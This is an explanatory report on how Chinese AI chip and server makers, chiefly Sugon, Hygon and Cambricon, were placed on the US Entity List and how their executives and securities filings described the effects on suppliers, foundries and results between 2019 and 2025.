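# How Chinese AI chip executives answered US Entity List designations, 2019–2025

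## What an Entity List designation does to a chip designer, and who was listed when

The US Commerce Department's Entity List identifies foreign organisations that nobody may supply with items covered by US export rules without a licence. Between June 2019 and January 2025 the department added six Chinese makers of AI chips and servers. Sugon builds supercomputers and servers. Hygon, in which Sugon holds a large stake, designs server processors. Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads and Sophgo design processors that train and run AI models. Sophgo is an affiliate of Bitmain, which supplies bitcoin-mining equipment.

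The heads of these companies answered in press statements, letters to staff and stock-exchange documents. To judge those answers, a reader needs to know which documents a company can be sued over and what a designation can cut off, which changed a good deal between 2019 and 2025.

### Who decides, and what the licence requirement covers

*Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* of the US export regulations sets out the procedure for adding and removing companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Entity List, but an End-User Review Committee decides who is on it. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. A majority can add a company, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list indefinitely.

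To add a company, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company is acting against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually publishes a paragraph of reasons but little of the evidence. It does not have to give public notice or take comments beforehand. Under the same regulations, a listed company may write to the committee's chair to ask for removal.

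Political concerns can also override the committee's decisions. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding more than 100 Chinese firms to the list, including the AI developer DeepSeek, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

A designation puts the legal duty on suppliers. Anyone, in any country, who wants to send the company something "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations, the US export rules) must apply for a licence. For all six companies, the requirement covers every such item, from chip-design software to an American office printer. BIS reviews the applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it will normally refuse them. It can still approve one, but few suppliers will plan a product around that chance, and the legal briefing *Commerce Expands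 EAR End User Controls with New 50 Percent Rule* equates a presumption of denial with an export ban.

The Entity List applies to individual legal entities, which is why the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names subsidiaries one by one. Until September 2025, a separate subsidiary was not covered merely because its parent was. That month BIS extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by designated companies, but it suspended the extension in November 2025 as part of a thaw in relations with Beijing. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027, so for now coverage again depends on which entities are listed by name.

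### One AI chip, from design to delivery

Most of the companies here are fabless, meaning they design chips and pay others to make them. They therefore depend on outsiders at nearly every step.

A chip designer rarely designs every circuit itself. It buys IP licences, which let it use another company's ready-made circuit designs, for parts such as the links between the processor and its memory. If that technology comes from the United States, a designation blocks new deliveries. The designer keeps the files it already has, so the loss affects its next generation of chips, which the old circuits no longer suit.

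Engineers then lay out and check the chip with electronic design automation (EDA) software, a market that a few Western companies dominate. Here too the damage can be gradual, because a designation doesn't remove software that is already installed. But updates and new versions count as new exports, and a designer moving to a newer manufacturing process needs tools that support it.

The next step is tape-out, when the designer sends the finished design to a foundry, a chip manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in mainland China. The foundry prints the circuits on silicon wafers. A packaging company then cuts up the wafers, joins the processor to its memory and tests the result, and the finished part goes onto a board and into a server. A designer that loses its foundry has no way to make its chips, and moving a design to another foundry means redoing much of the physical layout.

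After a designation, BIS lets through only shipments already en route aboard a carrier when the rule takes effect, so wafers still on the foundry's production line do not qualify.

A server maker like Sugon is exposed differently from a chip designer because it buys finished components, many of them American, and even the most basic designation directly cuts off the American ones.

### Why footnote 4 can close a foreign foundry

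For years, US export rules left a gap for chips made in Taiwan. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which defines what those rules cover, a foreign-made product bound for China generally falls outside them if controlled American content makes up 25% or less of its value. That calculation counts only what is inside the product, so it leaves out the American machine that etched the wafer and the software used to lay out the circuit. A Taiwanese chip can therefore have close to zero American content by this measure while depending on American technology at every stage, and an ordinary Entity List entry does not by itself stop the foundry from delivering it.

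The foreign direct product rule closes the gap by looking at how the chip came to exist. BIS applies a version of the rule to particular companies by attaching a mark, footnote 4, to their entries. A foreign-made item then falls under US export rules if it passes two tests:

- **How it was made.** The item is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or it comes from a plant where some essential piece of equipment is. Testing equipment counts.
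- **Who it is for.** The supplier knows that a footnote 4 company is a party to the deal, or that the item will go into, or help develop or produce, something such a company makes, buys or orders.

Suppose Biren orders wafers from a foundry in Taiwan. The order meets the first test if even one American machine essential to production is itself a product of the specified technology, and it meets the second because Biren is the buyer. The foundry then needs a US licence to deliver the wafers, which BIS will presumably refuse. The same tests apply to a packaging house in Malaysia or a memory supplier in South Korea.

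Footnote 4 applies however powerful the chip is. Another foreign direct product rule, which BIS introduced at the same time, in October 2022, covers advanced chips going to China that exceed certain performance limits, whoever designed them. A Chinese designer could slow its chip down to below those limits and keep ordering in Taiwan, provided it was not listed under footnote 4.

Read literally, the footnote also covers foundries inside China, because it applies to transfers within the country and Chinese foundries use American machines. But the rule is harder to enforce against them. TSMC depends on American equipment and customers and can hardly ignore BIS, while SMIC has been on the Entity List itself since December 2020 and has less left to lose. This is the main reason "we have moved to domestic manufacturing" can be a workable answer, even though the rule as written also forbids much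 of that manufacturing.

The second test is weak because it depends on what the supplier knows. In 2024 a chip made by TSMC turned up in a Huawei AI processor although Huawei had long been on the list, and Washington ordered TSMC to halt some shipments, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. BIS responded in January 2025 by requiring foundries to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or the foundry can show otherwise.

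Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the ways to overcome the presumption. Chinese designers of advanced AI chips now find it hard to use foreign foundries whether or not they are on the Entity List. Being listed mattered most in the years before that.

### The six designations

| Company | On the list since | Footnote 4 since | Entries |
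|---|---|---|---|
| Sugon | 24 June 2019 | 21 October 2022 | One, with nine aliases |
| Hygon | 24 June 2019 | 21 October 2022 | Three: "Higon" and two Chengdu Haiguang companies |
| Cambricon | 16 December 2022 | 16 December 2022 | Ten with Cambricon in the name |
| Biren | 17 October 2023 | 17 October 2023 | Seven with Biren in the name |
| Moore Threads | 17 October 2023 | 17 October 2023 | Three |
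| Sophgo | 16 January 2025 | 16 January 2025 | Eight with Sophgo or Sophon in the name or an alias |

Sugon and Hygon spent more than three years on the list without footnote 4. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) added it to 28 existing Chinese entries in its October 2022 rule, including those for Sugon and all three Hygon companies. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made outside the United States, where ordinary controls would not reach them. The other four companies got the footnote on the day they were listed. Sugon and Hygon in 2019 and Biren in 2023 were therefore responding to quite different measures, although headlines used "blacklisted" for both.

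The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave different reasons for listing Sugon and Hygon in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019). It called Sugon one of three entities leading China's development of exascale supercomputers (machines capable of a billion billion calculations a second) and wrote that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military users. BIS described Sugon as Hygon's majority owner and inferred a significant risk from that, but did not allege that Hygon itself had made any military sales.

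The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022) lists Cambricon for buying, or trying to buy, American goods that would help modernise China's armed forces. BIS gave the same reason for all 21 entities in a group that includes a research institute of the state electronics group CETC and several of its offshoots. It added that members of the group either are government organisations supporting the military and defence industry or have close ties to such organisations. BIS's explanation does not distinguish Cambricon's conduct from that of the others, so readers cannot tell which purchases it meant or which entities made them.

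The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Entity List Additions* (2023) lists 13 entities, none of them a Cambricon company, though some trade reports wrongly put Cambricon in that October 2023 batch. Ten have Biren or Moore Threads in their names. BIS listed them because they develop advanced computing chips, which can provide AI capabilities for weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance. It named no military customer or suspicious purchase.

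The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) lists Sophgo in a batch of 16 entities. It cites the development of advanced chips that further Chinese weapons and surveillance, and adds that the entities supply Chinese public security users and pose a risk of diversion to Huawei.

These differences limited what each company could usefully deny. Sugon could dispute how its customers used its machines, and Sophgo could dispute any link with Huawei. Biren and Moore Threads could deny much less, because their whole business was designing advanced chips and they had raised money on that basis.

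No removal of any of the six had come to light by late 2026, so all six are presumably still on the list. A check of every entry would be stronger evidence, because BIS does sometimes remove companies. It removed several Chinese entries in November 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule* (2025).

### Where a company speaks, and what a false statement can cost

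Companies still use the fastest form of response, a press statement or a post on their account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. When the November 2026 rule took effect, two Chinese chip designers outside the six, Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame, announced within a day that operations were normal, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). Biren said it had already replaced the affected components and services with domestic or in-house ones, but its shares fell to their lowest level since listing.

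A private company takes little legal risk under securities law when it makes a statement like this, since it has no public shareholders to mislead. A letter to staff carries even less risk. Companies send such letters to keep engineers from leaving, and the letters often become public only because someone leaks them.

Article 85 of China's Securities Law requires a company to compensate investors for losses caused by false records, misleading statements or major omissions in its formal disclosures, including prospectuses, annual reports and answers to inquiry letters. Inquiry letters are lists of questions from the exchange that a company must answer publicly before it may list or sell new shares. Directors, senior managers and the bank sponsoring a share sale are also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. Hong Kong, where Biren later listed, has its own liability for untrue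 statements in a prospectus.

Results briefings, where executives take investors' questions, fall in between. Regulators can punish a misleading answer, but a vague remark about "stable supply" is much harder to sue over than a figure in an annual report.

Sugon and Cambricon already traded in Shanghai when BIS designated them, so they had to account for the damage in their next reports. Hygon, Biren and Moore Threads were private, and first described the damage under the same kind of liability when they applied to sell shares two or three years later.

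Even then, a filing is not neutral. A prospectus lists everything that might go wrong in order to protect the company, so an alarming paragraph about US sanctions may be mostly a legal precaution, just as a cheerful press statement is meant to reassure customers. Companies can also withhold suppliers' names as commercial secrets, often starting with the foundry's. Audited figures for inventory and advance payments to suppliers are harder to slant in either direction.

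## Sugon and Hygon: the 2019 listing and the loss of AMD's support

The United States added Sugon and Hygon to the Entity List together, before any of the other four companies. Sugon makes servers, and the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences controls it. Li Jun has been Sugon's president since 2006. Hygon, founded in 2014, sells server processors (CPUs) and, since 2021, an AI accelerator it calls a DCU. Meng Xiantang chairs Hygon, and Sha Chaoqun became its general manager in December 2019, six months after the designation.

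Li also sits on Hygon's board as Sugon's nominee, so he, Meng and Sha all vouched as directors for *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2022), the formal disclosure announcing Hygon's listing on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies. All three can be held liable for it.

### What AMD had licensed, and what it stopped

Hygon's chips started from designs by AMD, one of the two big American makers of x86 processors, which most of the world's servers use. The two companies set up two joint ventures in Chengdu. When the Shanghai exchange sent Hygon a second inquiry letter, Hygon had to explain how the ventures worked, which it did in *关于海光信息技术股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市申请文件的第二轮审核问询函之回复报告* (March 2022).

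AMD owned 51% of the first venture, Haiguang Microelectronics, and 30% of the second, Haiguang Integrated Circuit, with Hygon holding the rest. Microelectronics handles production and may sell only to Integrated Circuit, which sells the chips to customers. AMD received one-off licence fees of about $380 million across the two ventures, a royalty on sales, and a claim on profits in proportion to its shares. The fees covered graphics processors as well as CPUs, so the AI accelerator presumably began from AMD designs too.

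Even without the designations, Hygon could not have counted on AMD's next designs. Shortly before they were announced, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told a conference in Taiwan that the company would not license its newer technologies to Chinese companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. adds AMD partner and other Chinese tech companies to export blacklist*. When the Commerce Department announced the designations on 21 June 2019, an AMD spokesman said that AMD would comply and was reviewing what the order meant for the joint ventures.

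Hygon told investors that AMD stopped providing technical services after the designation and that Hygon carried out the later development itself. But the licence stayed in force, and Hygon wrote that it had kept to the terms and that nothing had yet stopped it from using the technology.

AMD could also keep earning from technology it had already delivered, because the Entity List restricts what suppliers send to a company. At the end of 2021, two and a half years after the designation, Hygon owed AMD 58 million yuan, mostly or entirely royalties on chip sales. AMD's share of the ventures' 2021 profit was 226 million yuan, though the ventures had not yet paid any profit to either side. The bank sponsoring Hygon's share sale interviewed AMD's head of strategy and investment and its head for China, and reported that AMD had no objection to how the ventures were run.

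### Hygon cuts off its largest shareholder

The exchange also asked who was buying the chips. Hygon masked some customers' names in its answer, but "Company D" is almost certainly Sugon, because it is a server maker and a related party, and the US government put it on the Entity List in 2019. Company D bought chips worth 212 million yuan that year, 56% of Hygon's revenue. The sales then stopped. Hygon says it halted them because of the designation, and wrote into its contracts that distributors and server makers must not pass its CPUs on to restricted companies. Hygon also bought less and less from Company D.

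Hygon enforced American rules against Sugon, its largest shareholder, although both Chinese companies were blacklisted. The filing gives no motive beyond the designation itself. Hygon most likely wanted to avoid giving AMD a reason to end its licence, since its whole product line depended on that licence.

Another server maker, Zhongke Kekong of Kunshan, soon filled the gap. Sugon owned 30% of Kekong until June 2019, the month of the designation, when it sold the stake to a local technology firm. Li Jun and Meng Xiantang left Kekong's board the same month. Kekong's chairman and general manager, Nie Hua, had been a senior vice-president at Sugon until March. Hygon describes the sale as Sugon's own decision, does not give the exact date, and does not connect the sale with the Entity List.

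Kekong appears to be the customer masked as "Company A", because one sentence about Company A's prices uses Kekong's name. Hygon began selling to Company A in the second half of 2019:

| Sales by Hygon, million yuan | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Company D (probably Sugon) | 212 | 0 | 0 |
| To Company A (apparently Zhongke Kekong) | 119 | 571 | 1,524 |
| Total revenue | 379 | 1,022 | 2,310 |

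Company A also took over from Company D as a buyer of custom CPUs for machines that run fully immersed in cooling liquid. Company D was buying these chips in 2019, and Company A bought them from 2020. In 2021 Company A was the only buyer of Hygon's AI accelerators, taking about 14,000.

Hygon told the exchange that it had checked and that Company A had not resold its chips, directly or indirectly, to Company D. Kekong was not among the five entities that the Bureau of Industry and Security added in June 2019, so the designation did not restrict sales to it as it did sales to Sugon. It is less clear whether Kekong was a new customer or Sugon's old business continuing through another company. Their people and products overlapped, but by then Sugon held no shares in Kekong, and Kunshan local government bodies controlled half of it.

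### Did Sugon own Hygon?

The Bureau of Industry and Security had listed Hygon on the ground that Sugon was its "majority owner", but it gave no percentage.

Sugon held less than half of Hygon from 2018 on, according to Hygon's listing announcement. Its stake was 36.44% from December 2018 to January 2020, including the day of the designation. The next largest holder, a group of companies owned by the city of Chengdu, had 25.52%. Sugon's share fell to 32.10% by September 2020 and to 27.96% after the 2022 share sale. Hygon also says that nobody controls the company, because Sugon nominated one of eleven directors and no shareholder could choose most of the board.

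Taken literally, then, BIS was wrong. But the Shanghai exchange was not satisfied with the percentages either, and asked about control first in its second letter. It pointed to two partnerships among Hygon's shareholders. Former Sugon executives had controlled the first, Haifu Tianding, since 2017, and Nie Hua now did. A committee of four former Sugon employees ran the second, which holds shares for Hygon's staff. Before the share sale, the two partnerships held 12.41% and 6.99% of Hygon, which together with Sugon's 32.10% came to 51.5%.

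Hygon replied that these people had left Sugon voluntarily, that Sugon had not sent them, and that neither partnership acted in concert with it. Only 29 of its employees had come from Sugon. It admitted that Li Jun was one of four core members of the group of thirty-odd investors who took over Haifu Tianding in 2017. It also reported that voting shareholders had disagreed only once in three years, when the Academy of Sciences' holding company abstained on the election of a director. Such agreement is common in companies where nobody is contesting control, so it proves little either way.

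The exchange allowed the listing on the basis that Hygon had no controlling shareholder under Chinese securities rules. Hygon had good reason to want that finding, because it would have faced harder questions about its independence if Sugon controlled it. Even without the word "majority", BIS could point to Sugon's position as the largest shareholder, the shared personnel and a customer that took more than half of Hygon's output in 2019. The mistake would give Hygon an argument in a petition for removal, but it isn't clear that the petition would succeed.

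### What the exchange made Hygon add

In its second inquiry letter, the exchange told Hygon that it had not disclosed enough about the consequences of the designation. The exchange wanted a prominent warning about AMD and the suppliers of EDA tools (chip-design software) and IP (ready-made circuit designs) that had stopped licensing their technology. It cited Hygon's first round of answers, which showed that the performance gap between Hygon's chips and AMD's successors to the licensed design had widened since AMD's support ended.

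Hygon added text to the prospectus, most of which reappears in the listing announcement. In it, Hygon said that it had not renewed its contracts with some EDA suppliers, that replacing them would cost extra, and that worse relations with the United States could affect foundries as well as software and IP suppliers. In a separate section on Hygon's ability to stay in business, the listing announcement says that the designation had "a certain impact" on tape-out, the step at which a finished design goes to the foundry, and on buying EDA and IP tools. The announcement does not quantify that impact.

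Hygon understated the rule when it told investors that the designation limited trade in items containing a high proportion of restricted American technology. That threshold applied to many goods made outside the United States, but not to goods exported from the United States itself.

Hygon was in a better position on IP. It had bought foreign circuit designs for the links to memory and other devices. The purchases had no expiry date, so it could keep using the designs for as long as it made the chips that contained them. For the generation then in development, Hygon said it had replaced the foreign designs by buying from Chinese firms, commissioning outside work and designing its own. It named three Chinese suppliers but gave no comparable list for EDA, where the problem was still unresolved.

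### How much Hygon developed by itself

Hygon's claim to have carried on without AMD rests on the products that came after its first one, but its own delivery dates weaken that claim for the period before the share sale. Hygon relied on its second-generation CPU in its first years on the Entity List, and the chip brought in 77% of revenue in 2021. It had already sent samples to a customer, Company A, in June 2019, the month BIS acted. Hygon still had to get the chip certified and into volume production without AMD's services, which took until April 2020. But most of the design work must have come earlier, and Hygon's filing does not show how much AMD's engineers had contributed.

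The result was competitive for its time. Hygon compared its 2020 server chip with six that Intel released the same year, using a standard set of speed tests. On whole-number calculations four of Intel's chips scored 9% to 13% higher and two scored about 1% lower. (Intel had published results only for machines with four processors, so Hygon halved them.)

Hygon spent 4.57 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, according to its *2025 年年度报告*, and had 2,766 people working on it, up from 1,641 two years before. A team of that size, six years after AMD's help ended, is clearly designing processors. The annual report calls the product range self-developed and "autonomous and controllable". The 2022 announcement, by contrast, stated that the company's technology came from AMD's licence and that Hygon had to license anything it derived from that technology back to AMD.

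The joint ventures also still existed. Hygon's *2024 年年度报告* lists its stakes in them as 70% and 49%, which suggests that AMD had kept the rest. Haiguang Integrated Circuit made a profit of 2.9 billion yuan in 2024, more than the whole group reported for its own shareholders. If AMD still owned 30%, its share on paper was about 870 million yuan.

### Growth, and who paid for it

Hygon lost 83 million yuan in 2019 and 39 million in 2020, then made its first profit, 327 million, in 2021. It attributes the improvement to fast-growing demand and the first large sales of its AI accelerator. Its revenue growth over those years does not prove that the designation did no harm. Hygon had only begun selling chips in 2018, so revenue would have grown quickly with almost any successful product, and nobody can know how much it would have sold with AMD's help and an unrestricted choice of suppliers.

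Hygon also had project funding to draw on. In December 2018, half a year before the designation, it and Company D joined a research project whose name is redacted in the filing. Hygon had received 1.88 billion yuan through the project by the end of 2021. By comparison, its total research spending from 2019 to 2021 was 3.54 billion yuan.

Hygon then raised far more on the stock market, selling 300 million new shares at 36 yuan each in August 2022 for 10.8 billion yuan before costs. An Entity List designation does not by itself prohibit investment, and the buyers included the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a foreign state fund, which put in 600 million yuan.

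### The warnings shrink as the rules tighten

Two months after Hygon's shares began trading, BIS added footnote 4 to the company's Entity List entries, which extended US controls to many chips made for it in foreign foundries. Hygon's risk warnings shrank despite the tighter controls.

| Subject | Listing announcement, August 2022 | Risk sections of the 2024 and 2025 annual reports |
|---|---|---|
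| Entity List | Own heading, and again under ability to stay in business | One clause under reliance on a few suppliers |
| AMD licence | Own heading; loss of the licence could do serious harm | No mention |
| EDA tools | Contracts with some suppliers not renewed | Suppliers in general may be hard to replace |
| Effect on tape-out | "A certain impact" | No mention |
| Foundry | Not named | Not named |

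The surviving clause, which is the same in both annual reports, states that suppliers could break off business because of geopolitics or the company's being on the Entity List, and that replacing them would be expensive. In both years Hygon marked the section on risks from the wider environment "not applicable", and it did not mention footnote 4 in either report's risk section.

The type of document partly explains this. The exchange had made Hygon add several of these warnings to its prospectus, but annual reports don't go through the same line-by-line questioning before publication. Hygon may also have solved some of the problems, for example by no longer needing the EDA contracts it had failed to renew, but it does not say so in the reports. In the 2025 report, Hygon does state that it withheld some information whose release could harm the company or its business partners, as exchange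 rules allow.

The most important omission is the foundry's name. Both annual reports identify the five biggest suppliers only as "first" to "fifth", so an investor cannot tell whether Hygon's wafers come from Taiwan, mainland China or both, and therefore cannot judge how exposed the company is to footnote 4.

Hygon gives the supply risk only one clause, but its balance sheet shows a company worried about it. Its inventory of chips and materials rose from 1.07 billion yuan at the end of 2023 to 5.43 billion a year later, which Hygon attributed to meeting growing demand and keeping its supply chain stable. By the end of 2025 inventory had reached 6.41 billion, slightly more than the cost of everything Hygon sold that year. Advance payments to suppliers more than doubled in 2025 to 2.89 billion, which Hygon put down to long purchasing times and further "strategic" stockpiling.

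Hygon has grown despite losing AMD's support. Its revenue rose 57% in 2025 to 14.38 billion yuan, about 38 times the 2019 figure, and net profit rose 32% to 2.54 billion yuan. The gross margin on chips fell from 63.7% to 57.8% because materials cost more and packaging and testing capacity was short. Hygon credits the growth to demand for AI computing and to Chinese customers' shift to domestic products, a shift that American export controls have probably encouraged. It still depends heavily on one customer, an unnamed related party that accounted for 57% of sales in 2025, up from 40%.

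### The merger that did not happen

On 26 May 2025 Hygon suspended trading in its shares and announced that it planned to absorb Sugon. Under the plan, which followed on 10 June, Hygon would issue new shares to Sugon's shareholders in exchange for theirs, take over all of Sugon's assets, debts, staff and contracts, and raise cash from up to 35 investors. Sugon would be delisted. Hygon, historically the smaller company, would have absorbed its largest shareholder, and the merged group would still have had no controlling owner.

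*关于海光信息技术股份有限公司换股吸收合并曙光信息产业股份有限公司并募集配套资金暨关联交易预案之独立财务顾问核查意见* (2025), an opinion by Hygon's financial adviser, CITIC Securities, checks whether Hygon's plan to absorb Sugon through a share swap meets the rules on disclosure and shareholder protection. The plan offers shareholders who vote against it 136.13 yuan in cash per Hygon share and 61.90 yuan per Sugon share. The opinion gives no business case for combining the companies and does not mention the Entity List.

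The designation was almost certainly relevant to a merger, though. Both companies were already on the list with footnote 4, so neither would have taken on a new restriction from the other. A merger would also have put the chip designer and the server maker inside one company, and in 2022 Hygon had expected the Entity List to keep limiting its trade with Company D. Whether this influenced either board is guesswork.

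Hygon's board called off the deal on 9 December 2025. Hygon said the transaction was large and involved many parties, the plan had taken a long time to work out, and market conditions had changed considerably since the start, so the time was not right. It did not mention export controls in its explanation.

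## Cambricon: Chen Tianshi's statements and the company's filings from 2022

Cambricon designs AI processors, mainly for data centres. Unlike Hygon, it uses processor cores of its own design. Chen Tianshi, born in 1985, founded the company in March 2016 while he was a researcher at the Institute of Computing Technology, which controls Sugon. He is chairman and general manager, and in late 2022 he controlled 37% of the votes, according to Cambricon's *2022年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集说明书* (2022), the draft prospectus for a sale of new shares.

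Cambricon had traded on Shanghai's STAR Market since July 2020 and had never made an annual profit. Its board approved a new share sale in June 2022. The exchange was still reviewing the sale in December, when BIS put Cambricon on the Entity List with footnote 4, so within weeks the company had to describe the damage to its business.

### The February 2023 answer to the exchange

Cambricon named its main suppliers in the draft prospectus it wrote just before the designation. It bought wafers mainly from TSMC. Its EDA tools and ready-made circuit designs came mainly from the American companies Cadence and Synopsys and the British company ARM. ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States did most of the packaging and testing. Cambricon warned that some suppliers' products were scarce and exclusive, so it could not switch quickly at low cost. It added that more friction between China and the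 United States might do considerable harm to its research and supply chain.

BIS acted days later. On 2 February 2023 the exchange sent Cambricon a follow-up letter asking for its 2022 results by product line, and asking why its revenue mix kept changing and what it planned. Neither question was about the Entity List, but Cambricon brought up the designation when describing its plans in *关于中科寒武纪科技股份有限公司向特定对象发行股票申请文件的审核中心意见落实函的回复* (2023). The document carries a declaration in Chen's name, as chairman, that its contents are true, accurate and complete.

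Cambricon named the same six suppliers in the risk warning it now proposed for the prospectus, but dropped the passage about how hard some were to replace. It wrote that the effect on research had so far been limited, and that it expected no major harm to product development or competitiveness because the core technology was its own. It also warned that in the long run, changing suppliers would cost money and could hurt results.

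So Cambricon's warning became milder after the event it had warned about. The new wording applies "limited" only to research, and a company can keep designing chips for some time after losing the factory that makes them. Cambricon did not tell investors whether TSMC was still delivering. It kept an older sentence about its stable relations with its main suppliers, although since December TSMC had needed a US licence under footnote 4 to supply it.

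There is also no sign that anyone outside the company checked the claim. CITIC Securities, the bank sponsoring the sale, said it verified this part of the answer by reading Cambricon's reports, customer contracts and feasibility study, and by interviewing Cambricon's managers. It did not mention talking to any supplier, whereas Hygon's sponsor had interviewed AMD.

The designation did not stop the share sale, which China's securities regulator approved on 27 February. In April, Cambricon sold 13.8 million shares at 121.10 yuan each, 21% above the minimum price. It raised 1.67 billion yuan, according to Cambricon's *2022年度向特定对象发行股票发行结果暨股本变动公告* (2023). The 18 buyers included UBS, JPMorgan Chase Bank and Morgan Stanley, which together invested 254 million yuan.

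### Chen's remarks in August 2023

Li (2023) reported in *China's Chipmaker Cambricon Posts First Losses Narrow as AI Demand Booms* that Cambricon repeated the word "limited" in its annual report that April. Chen himself reportedly first addressed the subject at a results briefing on 31 August 2023.

Chen told investors that supply-chain factors had affected Cambricon's products to some extent, and that work at the company and its subsidiaries was continuing in an orderly way. He added that "non-commercial and non-technical factors" were clearly affecting the company and its industry, and he asked the media for more tolerance and support. These remarks come from Yicai Global's *Cambrian Chairman* (2023), a rough English translation of an article by the Chinese outlet TMTPost, so his exact wording may have differed slightly.

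Chen conceded a supply problem that had appeared in the February answer only as a future cost. He did not strictly contradict that answer, since it was about research and he was talking about products.

He was presenting poor results. Revenue for the first half of 2023 was 114 million yuan, down 33% from a year earlier, and the net loss was 545 million yuan. Revenue had grown by about 20% in the first quarter, so the whole decline came in the second. That timing would fit Cambricon running out of chips to sell, though its main customer for edge chips (used in equipment outside data centres, such as cameras and industrial computers) had also cut its orders in 2022.

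Yicai Global's article also reports, without confirmation from Chen, that TSMC had suspended supply, which disrupted the first 7-nanometre chip from Cambricon's car-chip subsidiary, Xingge. The subsidiary had reportedly dismissed nearly half of its software staff and kept only a few hardware engineers. Chen answered that the company planned its business according to the industry, the market and the supply chain.

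Cambricon's later accounts support the report of deep cuts. In its *2024年年度报告*, the annual report for 2024, Cambricon put that year's research spending on edge and car chips at 14 million yuan, after a total of 1.3 billion since the work began. The contraction also went well beyond the car business:

| Million yuan, except staff | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 729 | 709 | 1,174 |
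| Revenue from data-centre products | about 220 (forecast) | 91 | 1,166 |
| Net loss | 1,256 | 848 | 452 |
| Research spending | 1,523 | 1,118 | 1,072 |
| Research staff at year end | over 1,200 | 752 | 741 |

Cambricon lost more than a third of its research staff in the year after it said the designation's effect on research was limited. The designation may not have caused all of that decline. The company had lost 1.26 billion yuan in 2022 and had reason to save money, and other Chinese chip companies were also cutting jobs.

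Cambricon's total revenue barely fell in 2023, but only because it sold about 600 million yuan of complete computing clusters, whose main buyers are city computing centres. Sales of its data-centre chips, boards and servers as separate products fell by more than half.

### A turn to older or domestic manufacturing?

It would make sense for a company in Cambricon's position to retreat to older manufacturing processes, which more foundries can run, including Chinese ones. One of the projects in the share sale looks like such a retreat. Cambricon called it the "stable process" project and planned to spend 1.49 billion yuan on it. The money would pay for three edge chips and a design platform for processes from 7 to 28 nanometres. (A lower number means a newer process, which fits more transistors into the same area.)

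But Cambricon had planned the project before the designation, and gave mostly commercial reasons for it. Edge chips must be small and cheap and use little power, so older processes suit them. Cambricon also mentioned reliable supply, and in the same prospectus it promised to use both Chinese and foreign foundries. So it was already considering a second supplier while TSMC could still supply it.

The board then cut the share-sale money for this project from 1.41 billion yuan to 700 million. It did so on 15 December 2022, the date Cambricon gives for its designation, at a meeting Chen chaired. The directors had almost certainly voted before BIS made its announcement, because the meeting began at 2 p.m. in Beijing, 1 a.m. in Washington. In *第二届董事会第三次会议决议公告* (2022), the record of the meeting, Cambricon attributes the change to regulators' comments on its application and to its own circumstances.

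The regulators seem to have objected to Cambricon's plan to book 709 million yuan of development costs as an asset instead of an expense, since the cut matches that amount almost exactly. Cambricon itself had warned that this asset might lose value if the edge chips did not sell.

Cambricon seems to have dropped most of its edge-chip plan. In 2024 it spent only 14 million yuan on edge and car chips, and 541 million, half of all its research spending, on its top data-centre chip. It had given up much of the business best suited to older processes and concentrated on the chips that are hardest to make.

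Cambricon's share sale included 718 million yuan for a chip on an "advanced" process, which the company defined as 5 nanometres or newer. It wrote that only leading foundries could manufacture such chips. TSMC was the obvious choice, but it now needed a US licence. In February 2023 Cambricon kept the project in its plans without telling investors who would produce the chip.

Cambricon's purchases in 2024 came to about 3.2 billion yuan, nearly three times its revenue. None of its five largest suppliers had been in the top five the year before, and two were new to the company. One of those two received 662 million yuan.

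Cambricon does not name any of them, and it withheld the details of its major purchase contracts under the exchange's rules on secrets. The product history in its annual report ends with the Siyuan 370, which it launched before the designation, so investors cannot tell which newer design, if any, brought in the revenue.

SMIC is the most likely maker of Cambricon's current chips, because it was the only mainland foundry known to be producing 7-nanometre chips in quantity. The turnover among suppliers is consistent with a change of foundry but does not prove one, since some of the new suppliers could be selling memory, packaging or servers.

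### How the risk warning changed

| Document | Suppliers named | Supply risk from the Entity List | Replacing a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft prospectus, December 2022 | TSMC, Cadence, Synopsys, ARM, ASE, Amkor | Not yet designated | Hard to do quickly at low cost |
| Answer to the exchange, February 2023 | The same six | Effect on research "limited" so far | Some cost in the long run |
| Annual report for 2024 | None | "Certain" risk to stable supply | Some cost |
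| Draft prospectus, May 2025 | None | "Certain" risk to stable supply | Some products or services are scarce and proprietary |

The last row comes from Cambricon's *2025年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集说明书* (2025), in which the company asked to raise up to another 4.98 billion yuan, mostly for chips and software for large AI models.

Like Hygon, Cambricon became vaguer about its suppliers. It has a good reason to be vague that has little to do with misleading investors. A company that delivers to a footnote 4 customer without a licence may be breaking US law, and if Cambricon named that company, it would be identifying it to BIS.

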